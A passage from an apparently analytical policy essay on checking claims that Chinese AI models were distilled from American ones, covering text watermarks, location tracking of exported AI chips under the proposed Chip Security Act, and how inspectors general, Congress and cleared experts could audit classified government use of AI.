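On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the government was finding "watermarks of our U.S. large language models on many of the Chinese models", MeriTalk reported. He did not name the models or provide technical evidence. Cheung thinks Lee and colleagues' results support Bessent's claim. But Lee and colleagues tested models from 2024, and they examined the models' statements about themselves rather than checking their text for watermarks.

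The dates also make the claim doubtful for Claude. Anthropic announced on 14 August, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), that future Claude models would carry a watermark. It was still working on adding one to older models, including Fable 5. So unless Anthropic had already used an undisclosed watermark, a Chinese model could not have picked one up from Claude by the time Bessent spoke.

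He could have meant Gemini, because Google had already tested its watermark on some of Gemini's answers for a paper published in 2024. Or he may have been using "watermark" loosely for signs such as a model calling itself Claude. Either way, the public evidence does not support the claim that many Chinese models contain American watermarks.

Officials will be better able to test such claims in future. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched in the European Union since 2 August marks its text from launch. A model distilled from one of these could contain a detectable trace. The developer would have to run the test itself or lend its detection key to someone else, and a neutral laboratory's result would be more convincing than one from a company that competes with the accused.

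Claude's watermark is weaker in code, however, because a program often works only if the model chooses exactly the right word. Since Moonshot and MiniMax reportedly sought to copy Claude's coding skills, the test may be least reliable in the cases governments most want to check. The watermark also contains no information about the user, which protects customers' privacy but means a match cannot show whether the copier used false accounts or collected text that Claude's customers had published.

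### Where the chips are

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which are easier to count than copies of a file. Under the November export rule, exporters have to check who owns a data centre's customers. The check reveals only what the customers disclose or public records show, so Congress also wants evidence of where the chips are.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including regular inspections and software tracking. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel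 passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a trusted server. If a signal travels at speed *v* and the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

*d* = *vt* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. It could be in Malaysia, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A chip that stops replying may be broken, so someone still has to check in person.

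The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in saying so because he co-sponsored the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

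Nvidia's later actions support him. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company will require foreign businesses that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for American government audits. She also reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act had not become law at that point, but it probably will, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for decades.

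Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, argues that the act should require random inspections, since a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. International nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason. The act would also come too late for the many chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Deutsche Welle (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, said Moonshot probably trained its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right, a location check would have found those chips where they were supposed to be. To learn that Moonshot was using them, investigators would have needed the data centre's customer records or an informant.

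The Senate has passed a separate bill to encourage such informants by paying them 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This could help against insider schemes like the one alleged in Taiwan. The House still has to approve the bill.

### Models on a state's own machines

These methods reveal little about an army that runs downloaded or stolen weights on its own network. A watermark test requires answers from the suspect model, which the army has no reason to provide. Location checks might show that a building contains American chips, but not which model the chips run, and the checks don't cover Chinese chips.

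Outsiders rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as research papers, military advertisements for suppliers, and occasional accounts from defectors. The victim of a cyberattack can study the code it left behind, but can rarely tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which model. Intelligence agencies can learn more by spying, but they seldom publish what they find.

### Who can check classified use?

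Developers find it almost as hard to monitor the American government's classified networks. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and OpenAI's cleared staff cannot tell the public what they see. Any real audit therefore has to be done by people to whom the government gives access.

Inspectors general are the obvious choice to do this monitoring. They are watchdogs inside government departments, with legal powers to examine records and investigate complaints. The Pentagon's inspector general could compare an agency's requests to Claude with its legal authority to make them. But the defense secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, as long as Congress is told, and the president can dismiss an inspector general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many others in January 2025.

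Congress is more independent of the department and controls its budget. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate's version of the defence bill demands many reports and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set goals. Congress could use the same tools to make the Pentagon disclose how it uses AI, at least to the committees that handle classified matters. But those committees have small staffs and mostly depend on what the agencies choose to show them.

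The House's version of the FY 2027 defense policy bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme should help reveal models that malfunction, but it would be less likely to reveal unlawful surveillance, because the officials responsible would probably not report a model that did what they wanted.

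Outside experts with security clearances could add technical skills that inspectors and congressional staff often lack. They could test whether a model's safeguards still work, or whether it helps with surveillance that the contract forbids. Government testing institutes already do similar work on new models, but they test what a model can do and don't examine how an agency has used it. Outside experts would also depend on the agency for access unless a law guaranteed it.

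All of these auditors would need complete records of the requests, the answers and the officials who approved them. By reading a random sample, they would find common abuses but miss rare ones. If 1% of requests broke the rules, an auditor who read 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be about 3%. Auditors therefore also need to search for specific dangers, such as requests that combine Americans' location data with their browsing histories.

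The government can reasonably object to keeping and sharing such records. They would show which networks an agency is trying to enter and what it has failed to discover, which would be useful to foreign spies, and every additional auditor could leak them. But the military already keeps records of far more dangerous secrets, and it can require auditors to read the monitoring records inside a secure building. A small risk of leaks seems worth accepting to check a tool that could assemble files on millions of people without anyone outside the agency knowing.
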